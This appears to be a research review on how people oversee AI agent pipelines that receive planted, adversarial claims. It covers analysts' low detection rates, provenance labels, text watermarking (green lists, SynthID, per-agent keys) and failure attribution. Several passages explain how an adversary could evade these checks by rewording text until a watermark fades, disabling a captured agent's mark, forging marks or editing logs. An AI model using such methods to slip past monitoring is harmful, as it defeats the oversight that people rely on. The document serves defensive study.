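|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every answer | 20% |
| An alert that interrupted work when output was suspicious | 25% |

Even fewer people could explain the problem. With the notice at the start, only 2.7% correctly described what had happened. Before the tasks, about three-quarters of participants said they often check AI output and were confident they could recognise problems with it. Participants rated the medical task as the most serious, but noticed only 7.3% of the attacks in it.

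The interrupting alert helped most where the work was easy to check. In the web search task, detection rose from 9.8% with the initial notice to 50% with the alert, but in the travel booking task it rose only from 7.9% to 15%. These figures come from small groups. Li and colleagues also found that people who missed the attack often trusted the agents more after seeing reminders or alerts, because they took the warnings as a sign of a well-run system.

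The agent was compromised in every task, which made detection easy for the alert and left the study with no false alarm rate. Without that rate, we can't tell whether the alert helped people see what was wrong or only made them readier to say "unsure". Its advantage is also uncertain because the paper describes three groups of about 100 people in one place and groups of 183, 60 and 60 in another. In a feed where 5% of items are planted, if an alert were only as good as the analyst at spotting them, nine out of ten of its warnings would be false, and she would soon learn to dismiss it.

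Still, a detection rate below 10% is low, and these attacks were not rare. The participants weren't looking for them, just as people usually aren't when they work with an agent they have chosen to use.

### Testing the remedies

#### Planted test cases

Airports in many countries project fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then immediately tell the screener it was a test. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) examined whether similar tests help people find real targets. Students searched for a letter T among Ls, with a target in 10% of displays. Adding 50 test displays to every 250 real ones improved detection of the real targets. In a later experiment with 32 people and two kinds of target, the hit rate rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant increase in false alarms.

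The stable false alarm rate is weaker evidence of better sensitivity than it seems. If false alarms began at 1%, about the level in the first experiment, a slightly looser criterion could have produced the same gain in hits while raising false alarms only to 1.8%. Eye tracking gives better evidence, since people were more likely to look at the target because the tests had drawn their eyes towards similar shapes. Once they had looked at it, they were no less likely to miss it.

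This also limits the method. When every test contained one kind of target, people got no better at finding the other kind. Tests based on last year's planted posts might teach the analyst to look for last year's attack, and an adversary who learned what the tests looked like could write posts that look different.

Medical evidence is less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases into breast screening did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. Companies' experience with fake phishing emails is also a reason for caution, although companies usually send them to teach employees rather than to keep attacks frequent. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, found that training had no significant effect on whether 12,511 people at a financial technology firm clicked on or reported phishing emails.

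The insurer can also use test cases to measure the analyst's performance, because it knows how many tests she misses but not how many real attacks. It would need a lot of tests, since catching 14 out of 20 is consistent with a true hit rate anywhere from about 45% to 90%. Each test is also a false claim that may keep influencing her after she learns it was false, so the insurer should reveal it immediately and make sure it never reaches a client.

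#### Feedback and payoffs

Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every item whether they were right makes the shift towards strictness larger. When attacks are rare, nearly all of the feedback confirms that nothing was wrong, so people learn to expect no attacks. Exaggerating how many targets people have missed can push the criterion the other way, but an employer would have to deceive its staff and deal with the extra false alarms. Feedback that explains the answer may be more useful. Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive elements of learning and discriminability in anti-phishing training*, report that it helped people more than hearing only whether they were right.

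Penalties made no significant difference in the 2024 phishing experiment, and signal detection theory suggests why. Participants earned a point for each correct answer, and one group also lost a point for each mistake. Because the penalty was the same for a missed attack and a false alarm, it gave them no reason to move their criterion. To get the analyst to adopt a less strict criterion, the insurer would have to penalize a missed attack more than an unnecessary check, or stop complaining about unnecessary checks.

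It could also take away the choice of criterion. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment that asked people to pick the item most like the target in every display, even when there was no target, and this eliminated the effect of rarity. The effect returned when people then had to decide whether the item was a target. Picking a suspect every time would be too slow for airport screening, but the analyst could easily check the three most doubtful items each morning. Nobody seems to have tried this with a feed that mixes trusted and adversarial sources.

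#### Second readers

If two analysts with a d′ of 1 and neutral criteria read the same feed independently, and the insurer checks every item that either one flags, it will catch 45 of the 50 planted claims, compared with 35 for one analyst. It will also have to check 496 genuine items instead of 293. If the insurer checks only the items that both flag, it will catch 24 planted claims and check 90 genuine items. The second analyst adds some information but doubles the hours spent reading.

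Actual pairs of readers may gain less, because both people know attacks are rare and find the same claims plausible. Experiments have given mixed results on whether a second reader reduces the effect of rarity. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists paired searchers among seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried. Only one, bursts of frequent targets with feedback, increased detection, and it also increased false alarms.

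#### Automated pre-screening

As software gets better at removing attacks before anyone sees them, the remaining attacks become rarer and people become more likely to miss them. Sawyer and Hancock call this the "prevalence paradox". They add that an adversary could exploit it by keeping its attacks rare.

The paradox concerns the operator's performance, and the whole system may still be safer. If a filter removes 45 of the 50 planted claims, at most five can get through, even if the analyst stops paying attention. Without the filter, she would miss about 15. But the five that got past the filter may be the hardest to spot, and her employer probably can't rely on her to catch them.

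The insurer could instead use the software to choose what she reads closely. If it picked out 80% of the planted claims and 10% of the genuine items, she would have 135 items to examine rather than 1,000, and 30% of them would be planted. If her errors were independent of the software's, she would catch 28 planted claims and wrongly flag 29 genuine items, so nearly half of her flags would be right. However, she would not look closely at the other ten planted claims, and anyone who could run the same software could rewrite a post until the software no longer picked it out.

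## What can provenance labels and watermarks record, and who can read them?

The analyst has so far had to infer which items are planted by reading them closely or using software that looks for suspicious text. She would have less to infer if each item carried its provenance, a record of where it came from and what people or software did to it afterwards. A provenance label is a visible mark, such as "AI-generated" under a headline or an agent's name beside an item. Signed metadata is a note inside a file, which software can read and check for tampering. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that an AI system adds to content while generating it and that software can detect later.

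Most current schemes record only that an AI made or altered something. The analyst already knows this about every item in her summary. She needs to know which agent wrote each item, who supplied the material that agent read, and whether she has good reason to trust them.

| | Visible label | Signed metadata | Text watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it usually records | "AI-generated", or a name | Who signed the file and how they made or changed it | That one company's AI probably chose the words |
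| Who can read it | Anyone | Anyone with free software | Anyone with the secret key or access to a detector |
| If someone copies the text | Lost, unless they copy the label too | Lost | Survives |
| If someone paraphrases the text | Lost, unless they repeat it | Lost | Fades as the wording changes |
| If another AI summarises the text | Lost, unless that AI repeats it | Lost, unless that AI's software passes it on | Mostly lost, and the second AI may add its own |

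### Labels that readers can see

A visible label can be as specific as its designer likes. The insurer could print "forum agent, from a post by a three-day-old account" beside the claim about the terminal closure. But the label is separate from the claim, so if the analyst pastes the claim from the summary into a memo, the memo won't include the label.

*Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword* (Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues, 2025) describes a video that lost its label. A company had made a mock news report about a nuclear war between Russia and NATO to see how its clients would react to a disaster. The studio and graphics imitated the BBC's, but the clip carried a notice that it was a "fictional dramatization". In 2018, copies without the notice spread so fast on WhatsApp that the BBC had to issue a clarification. These copies still carried the BBC logo, which falsely identified the BBC as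 the source.

Labels are also easy to forge, because anyone can type a name or paste a logo. Even when a label is honest, readers soon forget it or rely on the claim anyway.

### Signed metadata

The main standard for signed metadata is Content Credentials, from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Camera manufacturers and photo-editing programs use it to record where an image came from.

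When a program creates a file, it computes a short digital fingerprint of the contents, writes a statement about how it made the file, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the statement and whether the file has changed since. A program that later edits the file can add its own signed statement that refers to the earlier one, so the file accumulates a history.

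With a history like this, the forum post, the forum agent's report and the finished summary could each have a signed entry pointing to the one before, so the analyst could trace the closure claim back to the account that posted it. However, a signature only proves who made a statement. The forum agent would truthfully record that it took the claim from a forum post, but the record would not show that a hostile party wrote the post.

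The method also works better for files than for sentences. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude models attach a credential to supported files, such as PNG and JPG images. If someone copies a sentence out of a file, the credential is not copied with it. Files can also lose the credential, for example through format conversion, re-saving or screenshots, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

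### How a text watermark works

A text watermark survives copying because it is encoded in the choice of words. The best-known design is the green list, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023 in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, the watermarking software combines a secret key with the previous token and uses the result to divide the vocabulary at random into a green half and a red half. It then slightly raises the odds of every green token. This may determine whether the model picks "overcast" or "grey" when either would fit equally well, but when only one word makes sense, the model will nearly always choose it, even if it is red. The division changes after every token, so no word is always green and readers see no pattern.

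Someone with the key can reconstruct every division and count the green tokens. In text written without the key, about half should be green. The test measures how far the count exceeds that:

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

Here T is the number of tokens, G is the number of green ones, and z is the number of standard deviations by which G exceeds its expected value. Suppose 130 of 200 tokens are green. The expected number is 100 and the standard deviation is about 7.1, so z is about 4.2. About one in 75,000 unmarked texts of this length would contain at least that many green tokens.

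Now suppose that 13 of 20 tokens are green. The proportion is still 65%, but z is only 1.3. If the insurer accepted that score as proof that an AI wrote a sentence, it would wrongly flag about 13% of unmarked sentences of that length. The software therefore can't reliably trace a single sentence, even if the analyst has copied it exactly. If she is working from memory, she probably remembers the meaning but not most of the wording, so the software has no exact text to test.

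Rewriting weakens the mark quickly, because the software needs each token's predecessor to work out which half was green. If someone changes one token in ten at random, about 81% of neighbouring pairs stay intact, and z for the 200-token passage falls from 4.2 to about 3.4. If they change half of the tokens, only a quarter stay intact and z falls to about 1.1, while a summary in new words removes almost all of the mark.

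#### SynthID and Claude's watermark

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text instead draws several candidate words according to the model's usual odds and picks one through a knockout tournament, using the key and the preceding words to decide each match. The detector checks whether the text has more words that score highly under the key than chance would produce.

Anthropic, which uses a version of SynthID-Text, compares it to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves look random to the players, but someone who knows pi could later work out where they came from. When Google DeepMind applied SynthID-Text to some Gemini traffic, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not change significantly.

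Watermarks are now common in AI-generated text and images. Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024 (Every, *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained*, 2026). Google and OpenAI also put SynthID watermarks in AI-generated images (Simons, *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text*, 2026). Anthropic watermarks text from Claude models released since August 2026 and has extended the marks to many older ones.

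SynthID-Text works no better than the green list on short factual items. Anthropic points out that the watermark can't act where only one word is right, as in the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*. Every's illustration uses a 55-word paragraph with only eight places where another word would have worked. In the marked version, seven of the eight match the key, compared with four in the unmarked version. If each match were a coin toss, unmarked text would match in at least seven places about one time in 28. A port notice made up of a terminal's name, two dates and a list of berths might offer even fewer choices.

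A longer passage still wouldn't identify the agent. Anthropic's key can only show how likely it is that Claude was involved, and the mark contains nothing about the user, the organisation or the conversation. If the insurer built all four of its agents on Claude, their text would carry the same company's mark. Someone could in principle use the marks to tell the agents apart if each ran on a different company's model, but they would need access to every company's detector.

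Very few people can use Anthropic's detector to check text for Claude's watermark, as the title of Stellman (2026), *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, suggests. Anthropic offers the detector to regulators, law enforcement, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and some other groups, and to selected companies that must check their own Claude output for legal reasons. An insurer that only wants to know who wrote its morning summary may not qualify.

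Companies have a security reason for such limits. An adversary with a detector could keep rewording a text until the mark disappeared, and one with the key could write text that appeared to come from Claude. But the limits also mean that the person deciding whether to rely on a claim usually can't check for the mark.

### What the law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificially generated or manipulated. It also requires organisations that use such systems to visibly label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that the duty to label text does not apply if a person has genuinely reviewed it and somebody takes legal responsibility for publishing it. The labelling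 duty also would not apply to a summary that only the insurer's own staff read.

Both duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Systems on the market by then had until 2 December to comply with the marking rules. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine for unmarked output as €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June 2026, is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties and includes an optional EU icon for visible labels. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the part for providers, according to Search Engine Journal. OpenAI had earlier dropped a plan to watermark text after its survey found that almost 30% of ChatGPT users would use the product less.

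For images, audio and video, the code calls for both signed metadata and a watermark. For free-form text, the advertising news site PPC Land reports that companies must watermark anything longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). According to the code, detection may be less reliable near that length than in longer passages. If each of the insurer's agents writes its items one at a time, most of them will probably be too short to require a watermark.

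The code requires very little information. The signed metadata must record whether an AI generated or manipulated the content, as IPTC (2026), a standards body for news media, explains. A fuller history of where the content came from is optional. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that specialises in video, objected to making the history optional while the code was in draft. It proposed requiring companies to record the tools and models used and the order of the steps, while protecting by default any data that could identify people. The final version kept the history optional.

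Companies that sign the code agree to keep existing metadata, where feasible, when their AI turns one piece of content into another. They must also offer a free way to detect their marks, and by 2 February 2027 they must adopt a shared system that directs people to the right detector. Until then, someone with a text of unknown origin has to try one company's detector after another.

California and China also require hidden marks. California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect in August 2026, applies to AI systems with more than a million monthly users. China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata.

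| | Does it cover text? | What must the hidden mark record? |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes | That an AI generated or manipulated the content |
| California | No, only images, video and audio | The provider, the system's name and version, the date and time, and a unique identifier |
| China | Yes | That the content is AI-generated, the provider's name or code, and a reference number |

Only California requires the mark to identify the particular system, and its law doesn't cover text. The law also lets companies leave out details they can't feasibly include. None of the three requires a record of what the AI had been reading, the detail that would have exposed the closure claim.

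The EU's guidelines on Article 50 come closer to addressing the analyst's problem in one respect. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, an AI agent that acts autonomously must disclose on whose behalf it is acting, and calling itself an "assistant" isn't enough. But this rule is for people who deal with an agent directly, so it would help a port official who received an email from the forum agent more than an analyst who reads one line of the agent's work in a summary.

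### Giving each agent its own key

A company that runs several agents can go further than the law requires and give each one a different watermark. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes one such method, Implicit Execution Tracing. It is designed for cases where someone has pasted the agents' combined output into an email or report and the logs showing which agent wrote what are missing.

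Each agent has its own secret key, which slightly changes the odds of its next word in a pattern that depends on the words before it. An auditor holds a register of all the keys. The auditor's software scores every token in a document against every key and averages the scores over a sliding window of 64 tokens, or about 50 words. It marks a boundary between agents wherever the best-matching key changes, and assigns each stretch of text to the agent whose key fits best.

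Nian and colleagues tested this on conversations among four, five or six agents that all ran on the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B. They compared several methods by the share of tokens each assigned to the right agent.

| Method | Tokens assigned to the right agent |
|---|---|
| Language models that read the text and guess | 19–32% |
| Statistical comparison with a profile of each agent | 73–77% |
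| Green-list watermark with one key per agent | 79–83% |
| Implicit Execution Tracing | 82–87% |

The language models, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, did little better than chance, which would be 25% with four equally talkative agents and 17% with six. Both models are well behind the best of late 2026, and the agents differed little in style. The comparison with the green list is more informative, and suggests that most of the benefit comes from giving each agent its own key, with the newer method adding only a few percentage points.

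In a separate test, Nian and colleagues examined whether the recovered names help identify which agent caused a failure. A language model read logs of failed tasks and named the agent at fault. It was right 54% of the time when the logs included the agents' names and 4% of the time when the names were removed. With names recovered by the tracing method, it was right about 24% of the time.

Much of that fall is built into the test, since a model can hardly name who caused a failure when the log contains no names. It rarely found the step where the task went wrong, succeeding 12.5% of the time with names, 9.7% without them and 10.7% after the method had restored them. Restoring the names did raise its accuracy at naming who was responsible to 24%. But even with complete labels it failed to identify them in almost half of the cases, since knowing who wrote each passage doesn't reveal which passage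 caused the failure.

The method also assumes that every agent cooperates. Nian and colleagues do not consider agents that suppress their own mark or forge another's, and they tested only non-adversarial damage to the text. Even so, translating the text into Chinese and back reduced accuracy by more than five percentage points, as did replacing a tenth of the segments with unmarked text.

This might help the insurer in some cases. Its forum agent cooperates in the relevant sense, because it applies its mark faithfully and only repeats what it has read. If the agents' own words reached the summary unchanged, the software could probably attribute a long passage to the forum agent. It would have more trouble with a 20-word item between two items by other agents, since a 64-token window would cover all three. If a fifth agent had rewritten everything in a house style, the marks would point to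 the fifth agent. If the hostile party took control of the forum agent, that party could turn the mark off.

### When the provenance is false

False provenance can do more harm than no provenance, because it makes a lie appear to come from a trusted source. Vaccari and colleagues measured this effect with 2,580 WhatsApp users in the United Kingdom. Each person saw a realistic picture of a WhatsApp message about climate change or voter identification laws. The message was either true or false, and it carried a BBC News logo and link or named no source. Participants rated its accuracy from 0 ("definitely false") to 4 ("definitely true").

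| | Credited to BBC News | No source |
|---|---|---|
| True message | 2.01 | 1.84 |
| False message | 1.89 | 1.65 |

People found a false message with the BBC logo about as believable as a true message without a source. The logo made true and false messages more believable by similar amounts, so it didn't help people tell them apart, which they already did poorly. On average, adding the logo changed the ratings slightly more than changing the message from false to true did.

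The logo also made people less likely to say they would ask the sender for more information, and more likely to say they would stay silent. It did not significantly affect whether they would check the message online. A forged source may therefore lead people to ask fewer of the questions that would have exposed it.

These effects were small, and the logo explained 1% or less of the variation in any of the answers. Participants saw one message in an imagined conversation, and the researchers did not ask beforehand how much participants trusted the BBC. An analyst who has relied on a port authority for years might give its name much more weight, particularly if she has no time to check.

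Suppose the adversary gets a trusted agent's mark onto 10 of the 50 planted claims in the analyst's 25-day feed. Without marks, she would catch about seven of the ten by reading them. If she has stopped looking closely at marked items, she will miss all ten. The marks might still save enough time to be worth using, but she should keep checking some marked items, especially those that would do serious harm if false.

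An adversary doesn't always need to forge a watermark, because anyone with an account can ask Claude to rephrase a lie and get back text with a genuine Claude watermark. The watermark would be accurate, since Claude did choose the words, but a reader would be wrong to take it as a sign of quality.

A watermark does not show that a text is deceptive. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press office could add an AI watermark to its own announcement by having Claude tidy or translate it. According to Anthropic, light proofreading changes so few words that the mark may not be detectable, but a translation carries the full mark because Claude chooses every word. A genuine port notice that Claude translated from Dutch could therefore test as AI-written, while a planted post that a person wrote in English would not.

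### When the mark is missing

The absence of a watermark is weak evidence about where a text came from, because text can lack a detectable one for many innocent reasons. Anthropic says a passage from Claude may be too short, may have been edited, translated or paraphrased, or may come from a model that didn't yet support marking. Some older models may also mark text unreliably when a developer changes the settings that control how random their word choices are. Text from another company's AI would not match Claude's key.

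A missing mark is stronger evidence that an item was planted when genuine items rarely lose their marks. Suppose the analyst's trusted sources mark everything they send, and none of the 50 planted claims among her 1,000 items has such a mark. If only 60% of the 950 genuine items keep their marks, she sees 430 unmarked items, of which 12% are planted. If 99% keep their marks, she sees about 60 unmarked items, of which 84% are planted.

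The insurer can't expect 99% with text from the open internet, where posts have passed through many hands and most never had a mark. It could come close with its own agents if each one signed every item it wrote and the software that assembles the summary rejected anything unsigned. That would stop an outsider from adding an item directly to the summary, but it wouldn't stop a planted claim that the forum agent repeated and signed.

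## How can people oversee a pipeline in which AI agents pass claims to one another?

If the forum agent has signed a planted claim, the analyst can at least look up its name. She may not see the name if another agent combines the claim with others before she reads it. Suppose the insurer replaces her summary with a multi-agent pipeline, a chain or network of AI agents in which one agent's output becomes another's input. One agent gathers material, a second summarises it, a third reviews the summary, and a fourth writes the only part the analyst reads, a report with advice for clients.

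She might overlook or forget a claim's source in a mixed feed, but in a pipeline there may be no source left for her to remember. Even with a perfect memory, she would recall only that she read about the terminal closure in the report, which doesn't help her judge the claim.

Summarising also combines claims from different sources in one sentence. The report might read, "Crane repairs and a month-end closure will reduce capacity at the terminal." The crane repairs come from a genuine port notice and the closure comes from the planted post, so no single source label would be right for the whole sentence. The closure is also more believable because it appears alongside the true claim about repairs.

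### How a claim loses its origin

The table follows the closure claim through this imaginary pipeline.

| Stage | The claim at this stage | What happens to its origin |
|---|---|---|
| Forum post | "Heard the terminal is shutting for repairs at the end of the month" | A reader can see the account, which is three days old |
| Retrieval | The same words, with a link to the post | The agent keeps the link but drops the account's age |
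| Summary | "Reports indicate that the terminal will close for repairs" | The agent drops the link, and one rumour becomes "reports" |
| Review | "Confirmed by several sources" | The agent finds two blogs that copied the post and counts them as confirmation |
| Report | "Clients should use a neighbouring port while the terminal is closed" | The claim is now an assumption behind the advice |

The claim's link to its source disappears at the summary stage, and later agents make the claim look stronger without adding any evidence. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that modify themselves, calls the first step provenance loss and the second "safety attribute laundering". It points out that later checks on the wording alone can't recover an origin that an earlier step discarded. The review agent could search for the claim again, but it might find only copies.

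Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026), in *LaunderBench*, tested whether AI models mistake copies of a claim for independent confirmation. They gave 12 models sets of five web pages about invented facts, such as a town's founding year. In 100 of these sets, every page ultimately relied on one weak source, such as an anonymous forum post whose author admitted to guessing. Seven models presented the claim as established in 29% to 96% of these sets. The other five (GPT-5.5, o3 and three Claude models) did so in at most 5%, but still accepted most claims backed by independent records.

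An adversary wouldn't admit to guessing, so a second experiment by Jiao and colleagues is closer to the analyst's problem. They wrote all the pages in the same neutral style and changed only which page cited which, so that the pages relied on either one origin or two. GPT-5.5 called the claim established in 4 of 100 cases with one origin and 93 of 100 with two. Claude Opus 4.8 and o3 also distinguished clearly between the two, but the other nine models made little or no distinction. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had never accepted a claim from a weak source earlier, accepted 53 with one origin and 62 with two. In the first experiment, it had apparently been responding to the guesser's wording rather than counting origins.

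GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini accepted nearly every claim in the second experiment, whether it had one origin or two. The study did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better, but companies often give the middle steps of a pipeline to cheaper models.

### Five agents in a row

Agents can also change a claim as they pass it on. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, passed single-sentence claims through chains of five agents. They used claims that the makers of a fact-checking dataset had found too little evidence to support or reject. Each agent had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next one, although it had no new evidence to check the claim against.

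Cao and Dou ran five-step chains in which either the same model did every step or five different models worked in a fixed order. They ran both kinds of chain with the text alone, and again with a record attached to each claim giving its support status, source, evidence and history. Software then compared each agent's output with the original claim.

| Chain | Same meaning as the original, after first agent | After fifth agent | Unsupported detail, after first agent | After fifth agent |
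|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, text only | 75% | 63% | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Five models, text only | 94% | 31% | 0.06 | 0.59 |
| One model, with record | 98% | 97% | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Five models, with record | 100% | 96% | 0.00 | 0.03 |

Unsupported detail is the share of a text's statements that neither the original claim nor the available evidence supports. It exceeded 50% by the end of the mixed chain without records. Of the final texts in that chain, 29% added to the claim, 21% contradicted it, 12% no longer contained it, and 7% kept only part of it.

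Mixing models may not have caused the damage. The share of claims that kept their original meaning fell most sharply, from 79% to 42%, when the fourth model (Mistral 7B) took over. Because the models always ran in the same order, the experiment can't show whether that model was unusually error-prone or had received claims that were already distorted.

The records made a very large difference, but it is less clear why. With records, the texts from the first three models in the mixed chain had a measured distance of 0.000 from the original claims, so the models were probably copying them almost word for word. Having a separate field for the claim may have encouraged this copying, regardless of what the other fields contained. Cao and Dou did not test the parts of the record separately. Copying works when an agent only has to pass on one sentence, but an agent that turns forty items into a page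 has to rewrite them.

Agents also sometimes failed to pass on the record intact. An output passed Cao and Dou's check only if it returned, in a readable format, the support status, source, evidence and history that the agent had received. In the same-model chains, between 84% and 94% of outputs passed at each stage. In the mixed chain, nearly all passed at four of the stages, but only 65% passed at Mistral's stage.

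These figures are for single stages, so fewer records will have passed the checks at every stage of a chain. If failures at different stages were unrelated, about 60% of records in the same-model chains passed all five checks (.905 × .843 × .919 × .936 × .915). In the mixed chain, the share can't be higher than 65%, even though 99.9% passed at the last stage.

All five models were small open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models might preserve both claims and records better. The experiment also had no adversary and no human readers, so it shows that a record can help agents pass on a claim unchanged, but not that a person would make better use of the claim. A planted claim is still false if it arrives unchanged, and the analyst benefits only if she sees its "unsupported" label and acts on it.

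#### Judgements that don't reach the next agent

An agent may recognise that a source is weak and then fail to pass that judgement on. Jiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly about the 100 weakly sourced claims, and it classified 97 correctly. They then had it write a briefing on each claim and answer a question from the briefing alone. It called the claim established in 76 of the 100 answers. When they attached its own classification to the briefing, the number fell to 3.

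The label helped much less when the model was bad at judging sources. GPT-4o mini recognised only 23 of the weak cases, and attaching its label only reduced the number of claims it called established from 96 to 73. When Claude Opus supplied the labels, GPT-4o mini and three other OpenAI models accepted none of the weak claims and all of the well-supported ones. A fixed English sentence worked as well as computer code, which suggests that the format matters less than preventing later agents from rewriting the judgement.

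For the insurer, this favours having one capable model judge each source and ordinary software carry its judgement to the report. But each test involved passing on only one claim. When an agent merges ten claims into three sentences, a person or a system still has to decide which judgements apply to each sentence.

### Finding the agent that caused a failure

Suppose a client loses money by avoiding a terminal that never closed, and the insurer wants to know where its pipeline went wrong. Researchers call finding the source of such a failure "failure attribution". *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the main benchmark for it, Who&When, which contains 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. For each log, annotators named the responsible agent and the "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned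 the failure into a success.

This was hard even for specialists. Three experts on AI agents spent a combined 84.3 hours on the logs, or about 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own annotations and sometimes disagreed about those cases until they discussed them. In many logs, several agents had made mistakes, so the experts had to judge which mistake mattered most. They also had to revisit websites to check whether an agent had overlooked information or the information was never there.

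AI models did much worse. In the original tests, the best method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for finding the exact step was right 14.2%. On the longest logs, accuracy at finding the step fell to nearly zero.

Newer methods do better, mostly because they organise the log before a model reads it. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) works backwards from the final error to trace how it spread, then checks whether correcting each suspect step would have prevented the failure. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) uses handoffs between agents and repeated content to select the steps that contributed to the final answer. Luo, Ling and Fang tested it on LongRCA, a set of 1,140 failed runs that average 156 steps each.

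| Test | Model that read the log | Right agent | Exact step | Given the task's correct answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best methods | GPT-4o | 54% | 14% | In half of the tests |
| Liao and colleagues, hand-built system | GPT-4o | 74% | 33% | No |
| Liao and colleagues, automatically built systems | GPT-4o | 67% | 50% | No |
| Luo and colleagues, all of Who&When | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 70% | 46% | Yes |
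| Luo and colleagues, LongRCA | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash or GLM-5.3-Flash | 52% | 22–24% | No |

A better model is not enough on its own. *CoEvo-RSI* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that five recent models that simply read the logs and answered found the exact step only 3% to 12% of the time on logs from the hand-built system. Random guessing would succeed about 4% of the time.

The insurer could learn more from these methods by looking at many failures together. Zhang and colleagues found that even their weak methods correctly identified which agent in the hand-built system caused the most failures. But if an adversary strikes rarely, there will be few failures to count.

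Who&When also differs from the analyst's problem because every log ends in a known failure, whereas a report based on a planted claim looks like a success until somebody contacts the terminal. The benchmark is also about finding an agent's mistake, but the agent that retrieved the forum post may have done what the insurer asked. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the step where an error first entered a run from the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. Here, the error entered when the agent retrieved the post, but the insurer might decide to fix the review step, which accepted copies as confirmation.

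### What current systems record

A pipeline can help people trace a claim only if it keeps the right records. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on this subject, which together cover records of users' instructions, searches, retrieved documents, calls to other software, changes to an agent's memory, and messages between agents.

Such a log can show what happened without showing what supports a claim. It might show that the summary agent read a port notice and a forum post and then wrote a paragraph, but it would not show which document each sentence came from, or whether that document was a good reason to believe it. Wang and colleagues therefore separate execution provenance, which covers everything that happened in a run and how those events were connected, from evidence tracing, which covers what supports or contradicts each claim. For example,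 a false item in an agent's memory can cause the agent to act even though the item supports no claim.

The links in such a record also differ in reliability. Software can log directly that an agent opened a document. A person or a model judges later whether the document supports a sentence. The least reliable links are those an agent reports about its own work, such as citations, because an agent can cite a document it didn't use or one that doesn't support the claim. If the report lists all of these as "sources", the analyst can't tell which to check.

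Wang and colleagues identify three gaps:

- Few systems combine detailed provenance with several uses of it, such as checking claims, finding faults and undoing damage.
- No benchmark in their catalogue tests the whole chain from original evidence to final action.
- The systems they reviewed rarely report having tamper-evident records, meaning records in which any later change would be detectable.

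The third gap matters most when the people who read a record don't control it. An attacker who took over an agent that could edit the log could erase the forum post from the closure claim's history. One remedy is to store a digital fingerprint of each log entry in the next entry, so that an entry changed later no longer matches its fingerprint. This would protect the record from later editing, but it would also preserve any entry that was false when written.

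The survey covers works found by following citations from 15 starting points, so systems outside that network may already fill some of these gaps. Companies may also protect their logs in ways they haven't published.

### Designs that could help operators

The evidence suggests five changes to the insurer's pipeline, but no published experiment appears to have tested any of them with people overseeing a pipeline that contains an adversarial source.

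| Proposal | Tested or inferred? |
|---|---|
| Attach provenance to every claim | Tested on AI agents, inferred for human readers |
| Show the source again at the moment of decision | Inferred from memory experiments |
| Keep trusted and untrusted material apart | Inferred |
| Display common origins | Parts tested on AI agents and on people, with mixed results |
| Withdraw everything that rests on a discredited source | Inferred |

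**Every claim would carry a record of its provenance**, with its original source, the evidence for it, and a judgement of how well that evidence supports it. Cao and Dou's results suggest that software, rather than the models, should carry this record, because models often damage it when they copy it. An agent that merges claims would have to list the numbers of the records it used for each sentence, and a separate check would compare the sentence with those records. If the record of which agent wrote a text is lost, agent-specific watermarks could help identify the agent, but not what it had read.

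Readers soon forget labels, so the pipeline could show the analyst the source again when she is about to send advice, with a note such as "This advice relies on one forum post from a three-day-old account. The port authority has not confirmed it." She would not have to remember the source, and she would know whom to contact. But people sometimes rely on claims they know to be false, so the note should also make the claim easy to check before she sends the advice.

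Such notes would probably be useless if they appeared before every action. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, warn that repeated requests for approval burden people, and that referring a decision to someone fails if they lack the context, time or expertise to make it. The insurer could show the notes only for advice that would have serious consequences if wrong and that relies on a weak or unconfirmed source.

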